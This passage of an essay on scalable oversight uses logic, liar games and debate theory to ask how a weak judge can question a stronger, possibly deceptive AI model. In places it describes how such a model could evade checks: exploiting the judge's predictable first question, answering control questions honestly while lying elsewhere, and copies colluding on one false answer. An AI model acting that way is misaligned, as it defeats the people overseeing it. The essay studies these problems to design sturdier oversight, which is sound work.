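Suppose the inquirer has established "A or B". In a deduction, the inquirer would have to consider both the case where A is true and the case where B is true. The game lets the inquirer ask which is true and, if an answer comes back, drop one of the cases. Or suppose the inquirer has established that some document extends the policy. A deduction would give the document a temporary name, say *d*, and reason about *d* without assuming anything else about it, whereas in the game the inquirer can ask which document it is and reason about the real one.

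The statements that introduce cases or temporary names in a deduction are therefore the ones that allow questions in the game. As Genot and Gulz explain, the shortest proof has the fewest cases and temporary names. An inquirer who can see which statements the shortest proof would use knows which questions to ask, assuming the source will answer them. The parallel covers questions whose presuppositions the inquirer has derived, but not yes-no questions asked without such a derivation, like the one about the dog.

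No algorithm can find the best deductive step in every case, at least in first-order logic, the standard logic of statements about "all" and "some". If C follows from the premises, a computer can find the shortest proof by trying all possible proofs in order of length. If C does not follow, the search may go on forever, and Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can always tell whether C follows. The inquirer doesn't know in advance whether there is a proof or how long the search will take. Therefore, no algorithm can find the best question in every case either.

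Genot and Gulz still draw practical advice from the result. An inquirer who has an idea of which cases must be ruled out for C to follow also has a good idea of what to ask. In the game above, the inquirer can see after move 2 that only an extension could save condition 11, and so asks about extensions.

### Does a weaker reasoner ask worse questions?

If choosing questions well takes the same skill as deducing well, a judge who reasons less well than the strong model should also be worse at choosing questions. The judge then couldn't make up for weaker reasoning by asking good questions, and would be weakest at choosing questions, the task for which the protocol relies on the judge most.

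This may be true of hard mathematics, but it is much less convincing for claims like the one about the permit. A computer can go through all 65,536 combinations of passes and failures in an instant, and the deduction is also trivial. Church and Turing's result concerns what no algorithm can do across infinitely many problems, so it doesn't prevent a computer from solving this one.

The judge's difficulty is different, because recognising the best question requires already knowing its answer. The shortest proof that the claim is false starts from the fact that condition 11 fails, so the best question is about condition 11. But before any checks, the 16 conditions play exactly the same part in the logic, so even a perfect reasoner would have no deductive grounds for starting with one rather than another. Hintikka remarks that successful cross-examination depends on being able to predict the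 witness's answers. A lawyer can often do this, but a judge with an unfamiliar file and a stronger AI model mostly can't. The judge needs evidence about where faults tend to occur, or a debater who has found one.

Deduction matters more when the conditions interact. Suppose a tax rule has 300 conditions, many of which apply only if others fail. There are then about 10⁹⁰ combinations. An algorithm could in principle decide whether the rule applies, but it may be far too slow. A judge who cannot follow the exceptions may well ask about a condition that makes no difference. Finite claims can therefore be hard to reason about even though they are decidable.

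Even then, the judge can get help with the deductive moves. Hintikka separates these from the interrogative moves because the results of a deduction do not depend on the answerer. If the judge writes the rule and the established facts in a formal language, a proof checker like Lean can confirm a strong model's chain of deductions. The judge then has to settle only the facts and the wording of the formal version. For everyday claims, then, Hintikka's result seems less of an obstacle than its assumption that all the answers are true.

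### Setting doubtful answers aside

Hintikka and his colleagues allowed for false answers. *On the Logic of Interrogative Inquiry* (Hintikka and Harris, 1988) describes an early version of the game in which Nature may give a false answer to an answerable question when no true answer is available. Hintikka's general solution is *bracketing*. The inquirer may tentatively disregard a doubtful answer, but must then also disregard every later answer that depends on it and the logical consequences of all these answers. If further inquiry supports the doubtful answer, the inquirer can reinstate it.

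Suppose the judge has checked condition 4 and accepted debater A's statement that the insurer's letter extended the first policy. The judge infers from this statement that condition 11 holds. Debater B then questions the letter. The judge brackets A's statement and therefore also the conclusion about condition 11, but keeps the result for condition 4. If B turns out to have quoted the wrong letter, the judge can restore both. To do this, the judge needs a record of which conclusions depend on which statements.

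With bracketing, the judge accepts an answer until there is a reason to doubt it. If the strong model says that the cover was continuous and nobody objects, the judge never brackets the statement. That default makes sense for a scientist reading instruments, but it is risky with a model that may be deceptive. The judge could instead record the strong model's answers as hypothetical until someone checks them, which Wiśniewski's distinction between hypothetical and information-gaining moves would allow.

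Hintikka treats the choice of what to bracket as a matter of strategy, not as part of the game's definition. His one suggestion is to examine how each answer could be false. A's statement about the letter could be false because the letter concerns another building, because it covers other dates or because someone forged it. This is useful advice, since each possibility gives the judge something to check. But nearly every answer could be false in some way, so the judge ends up with a longer list of checks and no guidance on where to begin.

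In his 1987 paper, Hintikka says that the best strategy will depend on how probable each answer is and on how these probabilities depend on one another, and that this mostly remains to be examined. Mutanen says more bluntly that settling whether an answer is reliable takes empirical knowledge of the source and is not a question for logic.

### Başkent's objections

Başkent (2016), in *Towards Paraconsistent Inquiry*, argues that inquirers should do without bracketing, because someone who asks questions in order to learn can't yet tell which replies to ignore. Başkent contrasts this with a "legal inquiry", in which the questioner already has enough background information and only wants the opponent to confess. Deciding which replies to ignore is a serious problem for a judge, who usually knows much less than the model under examination. Hintikka raises the same problem in a passage that Başkent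 quotes, where he asks how anyone could formulate realistic rules for accepting or rejecting every answer an inquirer might receive.

Başkent also objects that a strategy in game theory has to be fixed before play begins, so an inquirer who keeps whichever answers help to win has no strategy. This is a fair criticism of picking answers by their results, but it does not rule out a bracketing policy that the judge adopts in advance, such as "bracket any statement that the other debater disputes, until one of them produces the document", because a strategy can specify how to respond to each possible answer.

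The remaining objection is that wrong answers can be instructive. Başkent takes an example from the philosopher Imre Lakatos, in which a class discusses Euler's conjecture that the corners of a polyhedron minus its edges plus its faces always come to 2. This holds for a cube (8 − 12 + 6 = 2), but a cube with a smaller cube hollowed out of its middle gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. The class keeps both results and uses the conflict to work out what "polyhedron" should mean. But bracketing need not destroy such evidence, since the inquirer can keep a bracketed answer on record and ask why it was wrong.

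Başkent proposes a *paraconsistent* version of the game, in which a contradiction doesn't entail every sentence, although it would in classical logic. This version uses the philosopher Graham Priest's Logic of Paradox, which allows a sentence to be true, false or both. Başkent combines it with a logic of strategies, so that an inquirer can have a rule for responding to a contradiction. Lakatos's class has the rule "redefine the term", and a judge might have the rule "when the debaters contradict each other, open the document".

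That is a sensible rule, but a judge could follow it just as well by bracketing both statements and then opening the document. Changing the logic also invalidates some useful inferences. In the Logic of Paradox, "condition 11 fails" and "if condition 11 fails, the claim is false" do not by themselves entail that the claim is false, because "condition 11 fails" might be both true and false. The yes-no theorem also fails, since "yes" and "no" no longer exhaust the possibilities. And a judge may not need sentences that are both true and false, since two debaters usually contradict each other because one of them is wrong.

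More importantly for oversight, Başkent's results about good strategies assume a truthful answer source. The theorem about the best strategy also assumes that the source always gives the response with the highest pay-off. The system lets an inquirer reason despite contradictions, but a consistent lie about condition 11 produces no contradictions.

### Revising beliefs

Genot has connected bracketing with belief revision, the theory of how to change a set of beliefs when new information conflicts with it. This allows the inquirer to bracket the starting premises as well as the answers. Genot and Gulz describe a policy in which the inquirer treats every answer as true until a problem arises, such as two sources contradicting each other or an action based on the conclusion failing. The inquirer then brackets the unsafe premises and answers and continues with the rest. If no safe part remains,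 the inquirer has to reason with probabilities.

Genot and Gulz also mention *control questions*, whose answers the inquirer can already work out. A judge who has looked up the end date of the first policy could ask the strong model for it. A wrong answer would be a reason to doubt the model's other statements, but a right answer would be much weaker evidence for trusting them. A deceptive model might answer accurately wherever it expects the judge to check and lie only about the letter.

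When a conflict appears, theories of belief revision usually rely on a ranking of how reluctant the inquirer is to give up each belief. Suppose the strong model has said that condition 11 holds. The judge believes that the condition requires unbroken cover, that the file is complete and that the model is honest, but then finds nine days in March for which the file shows no cover. The judge must give something up. A judge who ranks the model's honesty lowest will bracket its answer, while one who ranks the completeness of the file lowest will look for a missing document. Both revise their beliefs correctly by the standards of the theory, which takes the ranking as given. Hintikka also complains that these theories ignore how the inquirer obtained the new evidence and how to obtain more.

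Therefore, neither Başkent's logic nor belief revision can give the judge a reason to doubt one answer more than another. Mathematicians have studied how many extra questions it takes to get the truth from a source that lies a limited number of times, but the questioner again has to know that limit beforehand. A judge who catches the strong model in a false answer about the insurance can bracket that answer and everything that follows from it, but still has to decide what to do with the model's answers about the other 15 conditions.

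## Choosing questions when the answers may be lies

With both Wiśniewski's logic and Hintikka's game, the judge still needs probabilities to decide which relevant question to ask first. The standard way to use them in information theory is to ask the question whose answer will, on average, remove the most uncertainty.

The uncertainty about an unknown X is its *entropy*, H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), where p(x) is the probability of each possibility. The unit is the bit. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a settled matter has none. The *expected information gain* of a question Q is

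EIG(Q) = H(X) − Σ P(a) H(X | a),

where the sum runs over the possible answers, P(a) is the probability of getting answer a, and H(X | a) is the entropy that would remain after it.

For a judge, X is the verdict. Suppose the claim about the permit is as likely to be true as false, so the verdict has an entropy of one bit. Suppose also that every false claim in past cases failed on exactly one condition. A quarter of them failed on condition 11, the insurance, and the rest were spread equally over the other 15 conditions. Looking up condition 11 then has a one in eight chance of finding a failure, which would settle the verdict. If the condition holds, the probability that the claim is true rises only from 50% to 57%, and 0.985 bits remain. The expected gain is 1 − (7/8 × 0.985), or about 0.14 bits, compared with about 0.025 bits for any other condition. Of the 560 ways to use three checks,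 the 105 that include condition 11 are now more informative than the other 455.

The judge can also consider how much effort each answer takes to check. If the insurance takes 20 minutes to check and the fire certificate takes two, checking the fire certificate yields more information per minute.

This ranking is only as good as the probabilities it uses, and a deceptive strong model could exploit it. If the model can predict that the judge will nearly always start with the insurance, it can vouch for applications that fail for another reason.

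### Answers with random errors

The calculation so far assumes that the judge looks things up in the file. Suppose the judge asks the strong model instead, and 10% of its yes-no answers are wrong at random. A survey of the field, Pelc (2002), in *Searching games with errors*, gives a formula by the mathematician Alfréd Rényi that includes the relevant quantity. If each answer is wrong with probability p, it carries at most 1 − I(p) bits, where

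I(p) = p log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) log₂(1/(1 − p)).

For p = 10% this is about 0.53 bits, so an error in one answer out of ten removes almost half of the information. The loss can be worse for a particular question. In the permit example, the gain from asking about condition 11 falls from 0.14 bits to about 0.05. Failures are rare, so 44% of the answers reporting one would be wrong.

An answerer who is randomly wrong 90% of the time is as informative as one who is randomly wrong 10% of the time, because the questioner can reverse every answer. At a 50% error rate, the answers carry no information.

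If errors are independent, asking three times and taking the majority answer reduces a 10% error rate to 2.8%. But a strong model that has misread the insurer's letter will probably misread it each time. Pelc describes a version of the problem for such errors, in which the questioner may not repeat a question. With one error and more than three possibilities, the questioner needs no more questions than when repetition is allowed, because different questions can overlap enough to expose the error. A judge could therefore ask which address appears on the letter instead of asking again whether it extends the cover. Even so, one misreading might make both answers wrong, which would count as two errors in the theory.

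### The Rényi-Ulam game

Lies, unlike random errors, can be timed to do the most damage. In the *Rényi-Ulam game*, the answerer thinks of an item and may lie up to a fixed number of times, and the questioner has to identify the item with certainty by asking yes-no questions. Rényi proposed a version with random errors in 1961, and the mathematician Stanisław Ulam later asked how many questions it would take to find a number between one and a million if the answerer could lie once or twice.

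Without lies, 20 questions are enough, because 20 halvings can distinguish 2²⁰ numbers, slightly more than a million. If one answer may be a lie, the questioner could ask every question twice and use one more question to settle the first disagreement. *A Conjecture of Ulam* (2014) describes this method, which takes up to 41 questions. Pelc proved in 1987 that the best strategy needs only 25.

Osthus and Watkinson (2007) give a short proof in *A simple solution to Ulam's liar game with one lie*. With q questions, each number could produce q + 1 different records of answers, one with no lie and one for each place where the lie might fall. Two numbers must never produce the same record, so n numbers require n(q + 1) ≤ 2^q. A million numbers and 24 questions would require 25 million records, but only about 16.8 million exist. With 25 questions, there are enough records.

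The strategy begins with 20 questions about the number's binary digits. One candidate then fits all the answers, and 20 others fit all but one. The next question asks whether the number is in a group containing the candidate that fits all the answers and some of the others. If the answer is "no", the answerer must already have used the lie, so four ordinary halving questions finish the search. If the answer is "yes", the questioner asks the same kind of question again with fewer candidates.

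Two lies raise the number of questions to 29 and three raise it to 33. When many lies are possible, each additional one requires about three more questions.

Suppose at most one of the permit's 16 conditions fails. The judge then has 17 possibilities to distinguish, which takes five questions if every answer is true and eight if one answer may be a lie. These questions ask about groups of conditions. If any combination of conditions may fail and the judge asks about only one at a time, results in *On Playing “Twenty Questions” with a Liar* (Dhagat, Gács and Winkler, 1991) imply that 33 questions are necessary. The judge asks about every condition twice, and asks a third time about a condition if its two answers conflict. A judge who has to send all the questions in advance needs 48, three for each condition.

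A known limit on the number of lies helps the questioner greatly. *Strategy in Ulam's Game and Tree Code Give Error-Resistant Protocols* generalises the game so that the questioner needs only the value of some function of the hidden item, just as the judge needs only the verdict. If the strong model could lie only once, the judge could ask three times whether all 16 conditions hold and believe the majority answer. A judge who caught the model lying about the insurance would need to set aside only that answer, because the model would have no lies left. No sensible judge would rely on this limit, since nothing ensures that a strong model will lie only once.

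### What share of lies a questioner can survive

A longer interrogation gives the answerer more chances to lie, so it may be more realistic to limit the share of false answers. Spencer and Winkler (1992), in *Three Thresholds for a Liar*, found that the limit depends on the rules of the game:

| Rules | The questioner can win quickly if the share of lies is |
|---|---|
| The answerer sees all the questions before answering | below 1/4 |
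| The questioner can adapt, and the limit applies to the whole game | below 1/3 |
| The questioner can adapt, and the limit applies at every point in the game | below 1/2 |

"Quickly" means the number of questions grows only with the logarithm of the number of items. Above these thresholds, the liar wins once there are enough items, however many questions the questioner asks. Adapting questions to earlier answers helps because the questioner can return to points where the answers conflict. A limit on lies that applies throughout helps further because the answerer can't save up lies for the end.

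These thresholds apply when the questioner can ask about any group of items. Dhagat and colleagues also studied questions about one attribute at a time and found them much weaker. With 16 conditions, a liar who may answer a sixteenth of the questions falsely can keep the judge from the right answer, however many questions the judge asks. This is because at least one condition will receive no more than a sixteenth of the questions, and all the answers about that condition may be lies.

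Asking about groups would raise the threshold, but the answers would take longer to check, as with the halving questions in Hintikka's game.

### A liar without limits

If the model can tell any number of lies, no choice of questions can guarantee the right verdict. Whatever the judge asks about the faulty application, the strong model can answer as an honest model would about a sound one. The two conversations are then identical, so any rule based only on the conversation must give the same verdict in both cases. The judge can tell the cases apart by checking the two insurance policies, because their dates do not depend on what the model says.

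The theory of questioning liars developed around noisy communication channels, and Pelc found it hard to think of practical examples of deliberate lying outside wartime. A limit on wrong answers is plausible when a strong model makes honest mistakes. If it has answered 2% of similar questions wrongly, a judge might expect a similar rate again, although the errors may cluster in the conditions that are hardest to interpret. A deceptive model's past record is much weaker evidence, for the same reason that its right answers to control questions are. Checking a random sample would expose a model that lied often, but would usually miss a single lie about condition 11.

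### Questionnaires that confuse a cheat

A judge might instead hope that the liar is not clever enough to know which lies will work. In *Complex Questionnaires*, the economists Glazer and Rubinstein (2014) consider a listener who can verify nothing and must rely on applicants' answers to a list of yes-no questions. Some applicants answer honestly. The others try to guess an acceptable set of answers, but can notice only simple patterns in the sets that succeed.

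In their example, an organisation wants scholars who are interested in at least two of law, economics and history. If it asks about the three fields directly, a cheat may notice that successful applicants who say "no" to one field always say "yes" to the other two, and following this pattern always works. Suppose the organisation instead asks about three books, each familiar only to scholars interested in a particular pair of fields. Qualified applicants will know either one of the books or all three. No single answer predicts another, so the cheat has to guess and succeeds half the time. The best questionnaire for this problem reduces the cheat's success rate to one third.

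Honest applicants always get the right decision under these rules. As the number of acceptable profiles grows, a well-designed questionnaire brings the cheat's chance of success close to zero, if the cheat's ability stays fixed. A cheat who can spot more complicated patterns may still get through. In the example with the three books, the cheat only has to notice how two answers determine the third.

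The permit is the worst possible case for this method because only one profile is acceptable, the one in which all 16 conditions hold. Even the least able cheat can see that every answer should be "yes". The judge could ask for details that vary between valid applications, such as policy numbers and inspection dates. But the strong model has read the file and is probably better at inventing consistent details than the judge is at designing questions to expose them. Limited cunning is one of the least safe assumptions a judge can make about a strong model, and it becomes less safe as models improve.

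### One speaker and one check

In *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2004), the listener can obtain some hard evidence. The speaker knows two relevant facts and wants a request accepted whatever they are. The listener can check only one of them. For example, an employer wants to hire a candidate only if they did well in both of their previous jobs, but has time to interview only one former employer. The listener commits to a rule in advance, and the speaker then says whatever is most likely to get the request accepted.

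This problem always has a best rule with a simple form. The listener asks for a full report and rejects the request if the speaker admits that it is unjustified. Otherwise, the listener tosses a fair coin. Each side stands for one of three actions: reject, check the first aspect, or check the second. After a check, the listener accepts if the report was accurate on that aspect. If both sides stand for the same action, the toss makes no difference.

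Even the best rule makes mistakes. An applicant who did well in both jobs can give the same report as one who did well only in the first and one who did well only in the second. If the employer rejects that report, the good applicant is wrongly turned down. If the employer checks one of the jobs, the applicant who did well only in that job wrongly gets the position. The probabilities of a mistake about these three applicants must therefore add up to at least 1, which Glazer and Rubinstein call the *L-principle*.

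With two aspects, the best rule is wrong at most a third of the time, whatever the proportion of justified requests. Rejecting every request is wrong only about the justified ones, so its error rate is at most a third if no more than a third of requests are justified. Checking a random aspect is wrong only about unjustified requests, and about at most half of them, so its error rate is below a third if more than a third of requests are justified.

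The same reasoning gives a much worse result for 16 conditions. Suppose a judge always accepts a sound application and has time for one check. Averaged over the 16 possible single faults, no rule for using the strong model's answers does better than checking a condition at random, which misses the fault 15 times out of 16. With three checks, the judge still misses it 13 times out of 16. If half of all claims are false because of a single fault, a judge with one check is wrong about 47% of the time, barely better than the 50% from rejecting every claim.

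Letting the speaker choose the evidence can work better when the claim is about an average. In another of their examples, a request is justified if two scores, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, add up to at least 1. A listener who ignores the speaker is wrong at least a quarter of the time, while one who accepts whenever the speaker can show a score of at least 2/3 is wrong only a sixth of the time. A high score makes a high total more likely, whereas a listener who sees the strongest of 16 conditions learns little about the weakest.

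### Two debaters

In Glazer and Rubinstein (2001), *Debates and Decisions*, the speaker has an opponent. Each of five aspects supports one of two debaters, and the listener wants to side with whoever has at least three. Both debaters know all five aspects, but the listener has time for only two arguments. To make an argument, a debater reveals an aspect that supports their own side, and cannot misrepresent it. There are 32 possible cases. The listener gets different numbers of them wrong under different rules:

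| Rule | Mistakes in 32 cases |
|---|---|
| One debater wins by showing any two favourable aspects | 10 |
| One debater wins by showing two of aspects 1, 2 and 3, or both 4 and 5 | 4 |
| Both debaters show one aspect at the same time, under the best rule | 5 |
| The debaters show one aspect each in turn, under the best rule | 3 |
| One debater lists three aspects, and the other wins by disproving one | 0 |

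When the debaters take turns, the best rule accepts only certain replies. For example, if the first debater shows aspect 1, the second must reply with aspect 2. Any other reply amounts to admitting that aspect 2 supports the first debater. People seem to judge replies in a similar way. Glazer and Rubinstein asked 58 students how to answer an expert's report that one television channel was better on Tuesday. About 69% preferred citing a favourable report about Wednesday over an equally favourable one about Thursday.

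The rule with no mistakes lets the first debater make claims without showing evidence. Applied to the permit, it works like the single-step challenge. With a capable and willing opponent, a judge who reads the evidence correctly needs only one check to avoid mistakes. Without an opponent, the same judge would accept at least 15 out of 16 faulty applications on average.

A strong model may lie as much as it likes and be far more cunning than the judge, but it cannot change the dates on the insurance policies unless it can tamper with the file. For oversight, the most plausible of these assumptions is therefore that the judge has hard evidence. This assumption fails if the strong model wrote the attachments or the applicant forged them. Such evidence is also harder to use when the judge asks whether something is missing, because no single page shows that the file contains no extension of the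 cover.

The rule for debaters who take turns suggests a way to handle missing documents. Once B has shown the gap between the policies, the judge can require A to produce a document that covers it. If A has read the whole file and replies with the fire certificate, the judge has good reason to conclude that no such document exists.

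## Game-theoretic semantics: the doubter picks the weak point

Glazer and Rubinstein's listener makes no mistakes under the rule that one debater lists three favourable aspects and the other tries to disprove one of them. Logicians use the same arrangement to define truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Independence Friendly Logic* (2009) recounts Hintikka's 1968 proposal to explain a sentence's meaning through a game in which one player defends the sentence and the other attacks it. This *game-theoretic semantics* is separate from his interrogative model.

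### The rules

The game starts from a sentence and a fixed set of facts. The *verifier* tries to show that the sentence is true, and the *falsifier* tries to show that it is false. Sandu (2013), in *Games and Logic*, gives these rules:

| Form of the sentence | What happens |
|---|---|
| A or B | The verifier chooses A or B, and play continues with that part |
| A and B | The falsifier chooses A or B, and play continues with that part |
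| There is an x such that … | The verifier chooses an object for x |
| For every x, … | The falsifier chooses an object for x |
| Not A | The players swap roles and continue with A |
| An atomic statement | Play ends. The verifier wins if the statement is true, and the falsifier wins if it is false |

An "or" sentence needs only one true part, so its defender picks the part. An "and" sentence fails if any part is false, so its attacker picks the part. Each move shortens the sentence, so every play ends.

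Condition 11 of the permit rule requires, roughly, that for every day of the previous year there is a document insuring the applicant's building on that day. The falsifier chooses a day and the verifier replies with a document. If the falsifier chooses 5 August, the verifier names the second policy and wins. If the falsifier chooses 10 March, the verifier loses whichever document it names, because neither policy covers that day and the insurer's letter concerns another building.

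The verifier can therefore win a single play of a false sentence if the falsifier chooses badly, so Hintikka defines truth in terms of strategies. A *winning strategy* specifies a player's move in every position and guarantees a win whatever the opponent does. A sentence is true if the verifier has a winning strategy, and false if the falsifier has one.

For the insurance sentence, the verifier would need a *Skolem function* f that assigns to each day d a document f(d) that insures the building on that day. Hintikka (2006), in *Truth, Negation and Other Basic Notions of Logic*, argues that only such functions make quantified sentences true. The falsifier needs only one date in the gap.

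One of the two players in this game always has a winning strategy, which can be shown by working backwards. At the last move, either the player choosing has a winning option, or every option loses and the opponent wins. Each of these positions is therefore a win for one player or the other, so the same reasoning applies to the move before, and so on back to the start. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Games* notes that Ernst Zermelo knew this in 1913. It adds that the game agrees with Alfred Tarski's standard definition of truth, given the axiom of choice, an assumption of set theory that matters here only for infinite collections.

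### One condition, one check

Debater A is the verifier and debater B the falsifier. The 16-condition claim has the form C₁ ∧ … ∧ C₁₆, so B moves first and names condition 11. If the judge can check the whole condition at once, the play ends there. If not, B names 10 March, A names the insurer's letter, and the judge only has to check whether the letter shows that the applicant's building was insured on that day.

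B picks the condition no matter who speaks first. Suppose B opens by asserting that the application does *not* meet all 16 conditions. B starts as the verifier, but the "not" swaps the roles, so B becomes the falsifier, who picks the condition.

Glazer and Rubinstein's rule follows from the same table. "At least three of the five aspects favour A" means that there are three aspects, each of which favours A. The verifier picks the three, the falsifier picks one of them, and the listener checks it.

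The judge no longer needs a questioning strategy, because the players make all the choices. The judge only has to check the last fact and enforce the rules. A player's assertions are also not moves in the game, so if A says that the cover was continuous, this cannot lead the judge down the wrong branch, as it could in a search scenario.

However, Hintikka's definition doesn't include a judge. It depends on what the players could do, while a real judge sees what they did. If B picks condition 4, A wins with a false claim. If B picks at random, B does no better than a judge who draws a number. The result of a play is good evidence only if the judge has reason to think the loser played well.

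Whether the doubter picks the weak point depends partly on what the players want. Hintikka cast the verifier as "Myself" and the falsifier as a hostile Nature, and linked the moves to seeking and finding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that this story is unconvincing, because Nature's motives make no difference and nothing in the game corresponds to seeking. An opposing debater rewarded in training for winning fits the falsifier's role better than Nature does.

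### Moves that a player cannot see

In the games so far, each player sees every earlier move. In 1989 Hintikka and Sandu introduced *independence-friendly logic*, or IF logic, in which a player may have to choose without seeing some earlier moves. They write (∃y/∀x) for "there is a y that does not depend on x".

Suppose A argues that the insurer's letter saves condition 11, because (1) the letter extends the cover of "the building" and (2) "the building" is the one in the application. In fact the letter is about a warehouse and the application is about a shop. B may challenge either part, and A then says which building the phrase refers to:

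| Part that B challenges | A says "the warehouse" | A says "the shop" |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The letter covers the building | True | False |
| 2. The application is for the building | False | True |

If A sees B's move first, A can always win, even though the argument is worthless. A says "the warehouse" when B challenges part 1 and "the shop" when B challenges part 2.

If A can't see B's choice, A has to settle on one building, and either answer loses to one of B's challenges, so A no longer has a winning strategy. B doesn't have one either, because A might guess right. In IF logic the sentence is therefore neither true nor false. Zermelo's result doesn't apply, because it assumes that players can see earlier moves.

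This is the game of Matching Pennies, in which one player wins if two hidden coins match. *Linear Programming Tools for Analyzing Strategic Games of Independence-Friendly Logic and Applications* (Sevenster, 2014) gives such sentences a value, the verifier's chance of winning when both players randomise optimally. The value is 1/n when there are n objects to match, so with two objects, hiding B's move reduces A's chance of winning from certainty to one half.

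Hidden moves can hurt an honest player just as much. Suppose another applicant's building was insured all year under two policies, one after the other. If A has to name a policy without knowing which day B has chosen, A can be sure of winning only half the time, even though the cover was continuous. A protocol should therefore hide only what an honest answer wouldn't depend on. The right policy depends on the day, but the meaning of "the building" should not depend on which part of the argument B attacks.

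### Questioning a separate copy

Researchers have proposed a form of debate in which the opposing debater, B, may cross-examine a separate copy of the other debater, A, that has not seen the rest of the exchange. B could ask this copy what "the building" means. If the copy answers "the warehouse", B challenges part 2. If A then switches to "the shop", B shows the judge both answers. This lets B expose an ambiguity that A could otherwise exploit.

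The resemblance to IF logic is only an analogy, because a player in the semantic game loses by ending at a false statement, not by being inconsistent. But the logic helps explain why B needs a copy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on IF logic, it makes no sense to call a move independent from a single play. Independence is a property of A's whole strategy. From one answer, B can't tell whether A would have said "the warehouse" whatever B had challenged. The copy gives B a second answer to compare with the first.

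A simpler remedy for one ambiguous phrase is to make A define it before B chooses what to challenge. In this example, A has a winning strategy with B's move hidden exactly when A has one moving first. But a long argument may contain too many terms to define in advance, and with a copy B can ask about only the ones that matter.

B can check more by questioning two copies of A. Suppose A claims that the countries on a large map can be coloured with three colours so that no neighbours share a colour. B asks each copy for the colour of one country, and neither copy sees the other's question. If B asks both about the same country, they must give the same colour, and if B asks about neighbours, they must give different ones. A single player who saw both questions could make up two suitable colours, but two separated players can be certain of winning only if they both answer from the same complete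 and correct colouring. The judge has to check only two answers.

IF logic's extra expressive power comes from splitting one side into players who do not share a memory. Sandu reports a theorem by Sevenster that if players must remember all their own moves and everything they once knew, an IF sentence can express no more than an ordinary first-order sentence.

Complexity theory has a matching result for formulas whose variables are true or false. *On Quantified Propositional Logics and the Exponential Time Hierarchy* groups the hidden-move version of these formulas with IF logic. According to *Solving Dependency Quantified Boolean Formulas Using Quantifier Localization* (2019), hiding moves from the players raises the complexity of deciding such formulas from PSPACE-complete to NEXPTIME-complete. Questioning isolated copies similarly extends what debate can decide in theory.

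The isolation has to be complete, because players on the same side can signal to each other. Suppose the falsifier picks 0 or 1, and a player on the verifier's side must match the number without seeing it. If a partner who has seen the number can first make a harmless-looking move, the partner can repeat the number and the player can copy it. Bridge partners share information through their public bids in the same way. A copy of A that sees even a few sentences of the debate might work out which answer A needs.

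Players can also win without any signal by agreeing on a policy. If two partners have to choose the same number without seeing each other's choice, both can follow the rule "always choose 0". Copies of a deceptive model could all claim that the letter is about the shop. Comparing their answers would not reveal the deception, so the judge would have to open the letter.

### Strategies that nobody can follow

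A sentence is true if the verifier has a winning strategy, even if no player could ever find it. Consider the sentence "Every computer program either stops or runs for ever". The falsifier names a program and the verifier picks a side. If the verifier says that the program stops, the verifier must also name a number of steps within which it stops. If the verifier says that the program runs for ever, the falsifier names the number instead. Anyone can then test the number by running the program for that many steps. The sentence is obviously true, so a winning strategy exists. But no algorithm can follow one, because the algorithm would have to determine whether any given program stops, which Turing proved impossible.

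Hintikka wanted games that people could play, so in 1996 he suggested allowing only strategies that a computer could follow. Boyer and Sandu (2012), in *Between proof and truth*, found that a sentence can then be provable from the standard axioms of arithmetic without being true in the game's sense, because the verifier has no computable winning strategy for it. They restore a link between proof and winning strategies by letting the verifier take moves back. In the example, the verifier first says that the program runs for ever. If the falsifier names a number of steps within which it stops, the verifier takes back the first answer, says that the program stops and gives the same number.

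This rule makes sense in logic, but it can give a judge more work. If A could withdraw the insurer's letter after losing on it and keep trying other documents, the judge would have to check each one.

Given enough time, a computer could find a winning strategy for a finite claim like the one about the permit by trying every possibility. B can probably read several hundred pages and find the gap in March, but a false argument may be so long that neither debater can find its flaw in the time available. B then loses even though the falsifier has a winning strategy.

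### Claims without a checkable last fact

Play ends at an atomic statement, and Sandu points out that the game is playable only if someone can decide whether that statement is true. Suppose condition 9 requires "adequate" access for fire engines, but the rule doesn't say how wide the road must be. If B picks condition 9, play ends at "the access is adequate", and the judge can't tell who has won even after measuring the road.

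Hintikka discusses the word "bald", which may be neither true nor false of a particular person. If an atomic statement can lack a truth value, there may be no winning strategy for either player, even without hidden moves, and "A or not A" is no longer guaranteed to be true.

Turning English into a formula can also change the claim. One of Hintikka's examples says of a particular problem that there is somebody such that, if that person can solve it, everybody can. The obvious translation is ∃x(S(x) → ∀y S(y)), where S(x) means that x can solve the problem and P → Q means "not P, or Q". The verifier can always win this game. If somebody can't solve the problem, the verifier names that person and chooses "not P". If everybody can, the verifier names anyone and chooses Q. So the formula is true of every problem, although the English sentence clearly is not. A debater allowed to write the formula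 could win an argument about a claim that nobody had meant to make. The judge therefore has to settle the wording before play begins, and may need expert help.

Some claims have no weak point for B to pick. Suppose the last condition is that the project's benefits must outweigh the harm to its neighbours. If B names the noise, A can admit that it is real and still maintain that the benefits are greater. Glazer and Rubinstein's five aspects worked because each counted equally and three were enough. If nobody has said how much each benefit and harm counts, B cannot refute the claim by picking one of them, and the judge has to weigh them all.

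## Complexity theory of debate: the opponent chooses what is checked

For a claim like the one about the permit, the falsifier only has to name the condition that fails. Complexity theorists study much longer games of this kind. They ask which questions a judge with little time can settle by watching two capable players, when working out the answer alone would take far too long.

Complexity theorists sort questions into classes by the resources needed to answer them. *P* contains the questions that a computer can answer in *polynomial time*, meaning the number of steps is at most a fixed power of the input's length. Theorists often use this as a rough definition of what is practical, and they model the judge as a polynomial-time algorithm. *NP* contains the questions whose "yes" answers have a proof that such a judge could check.

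*PSPACE* contains the questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One of them is whether the first player can force a win in a game of Go with a limit on the number of moves. A program can try every line of play in turn and reuse the same memory, but this might take longer than the age of the universe. *NEXP* is larger still. Its "yes" answers also have proofs that a computer can check step by step, but these can be exponentially long. A question of 100 symbols could have a proof of 2¹⁰⁰ symbols, which nobody could read or store.

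### Why debate reaches PSPACE

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm H and worked out what it could decide with the help of perfect debaters. On its own, H can decide the questions in P. If debater A may first make a statement x, the answer to question q is "yes" when some x passes H's check, or ∃x H(q, x). This gives NP. If debater B may reply with y, the answer is "yes" when A has a statement that survives every reply, or ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y). Each further statement adds a quantifier:

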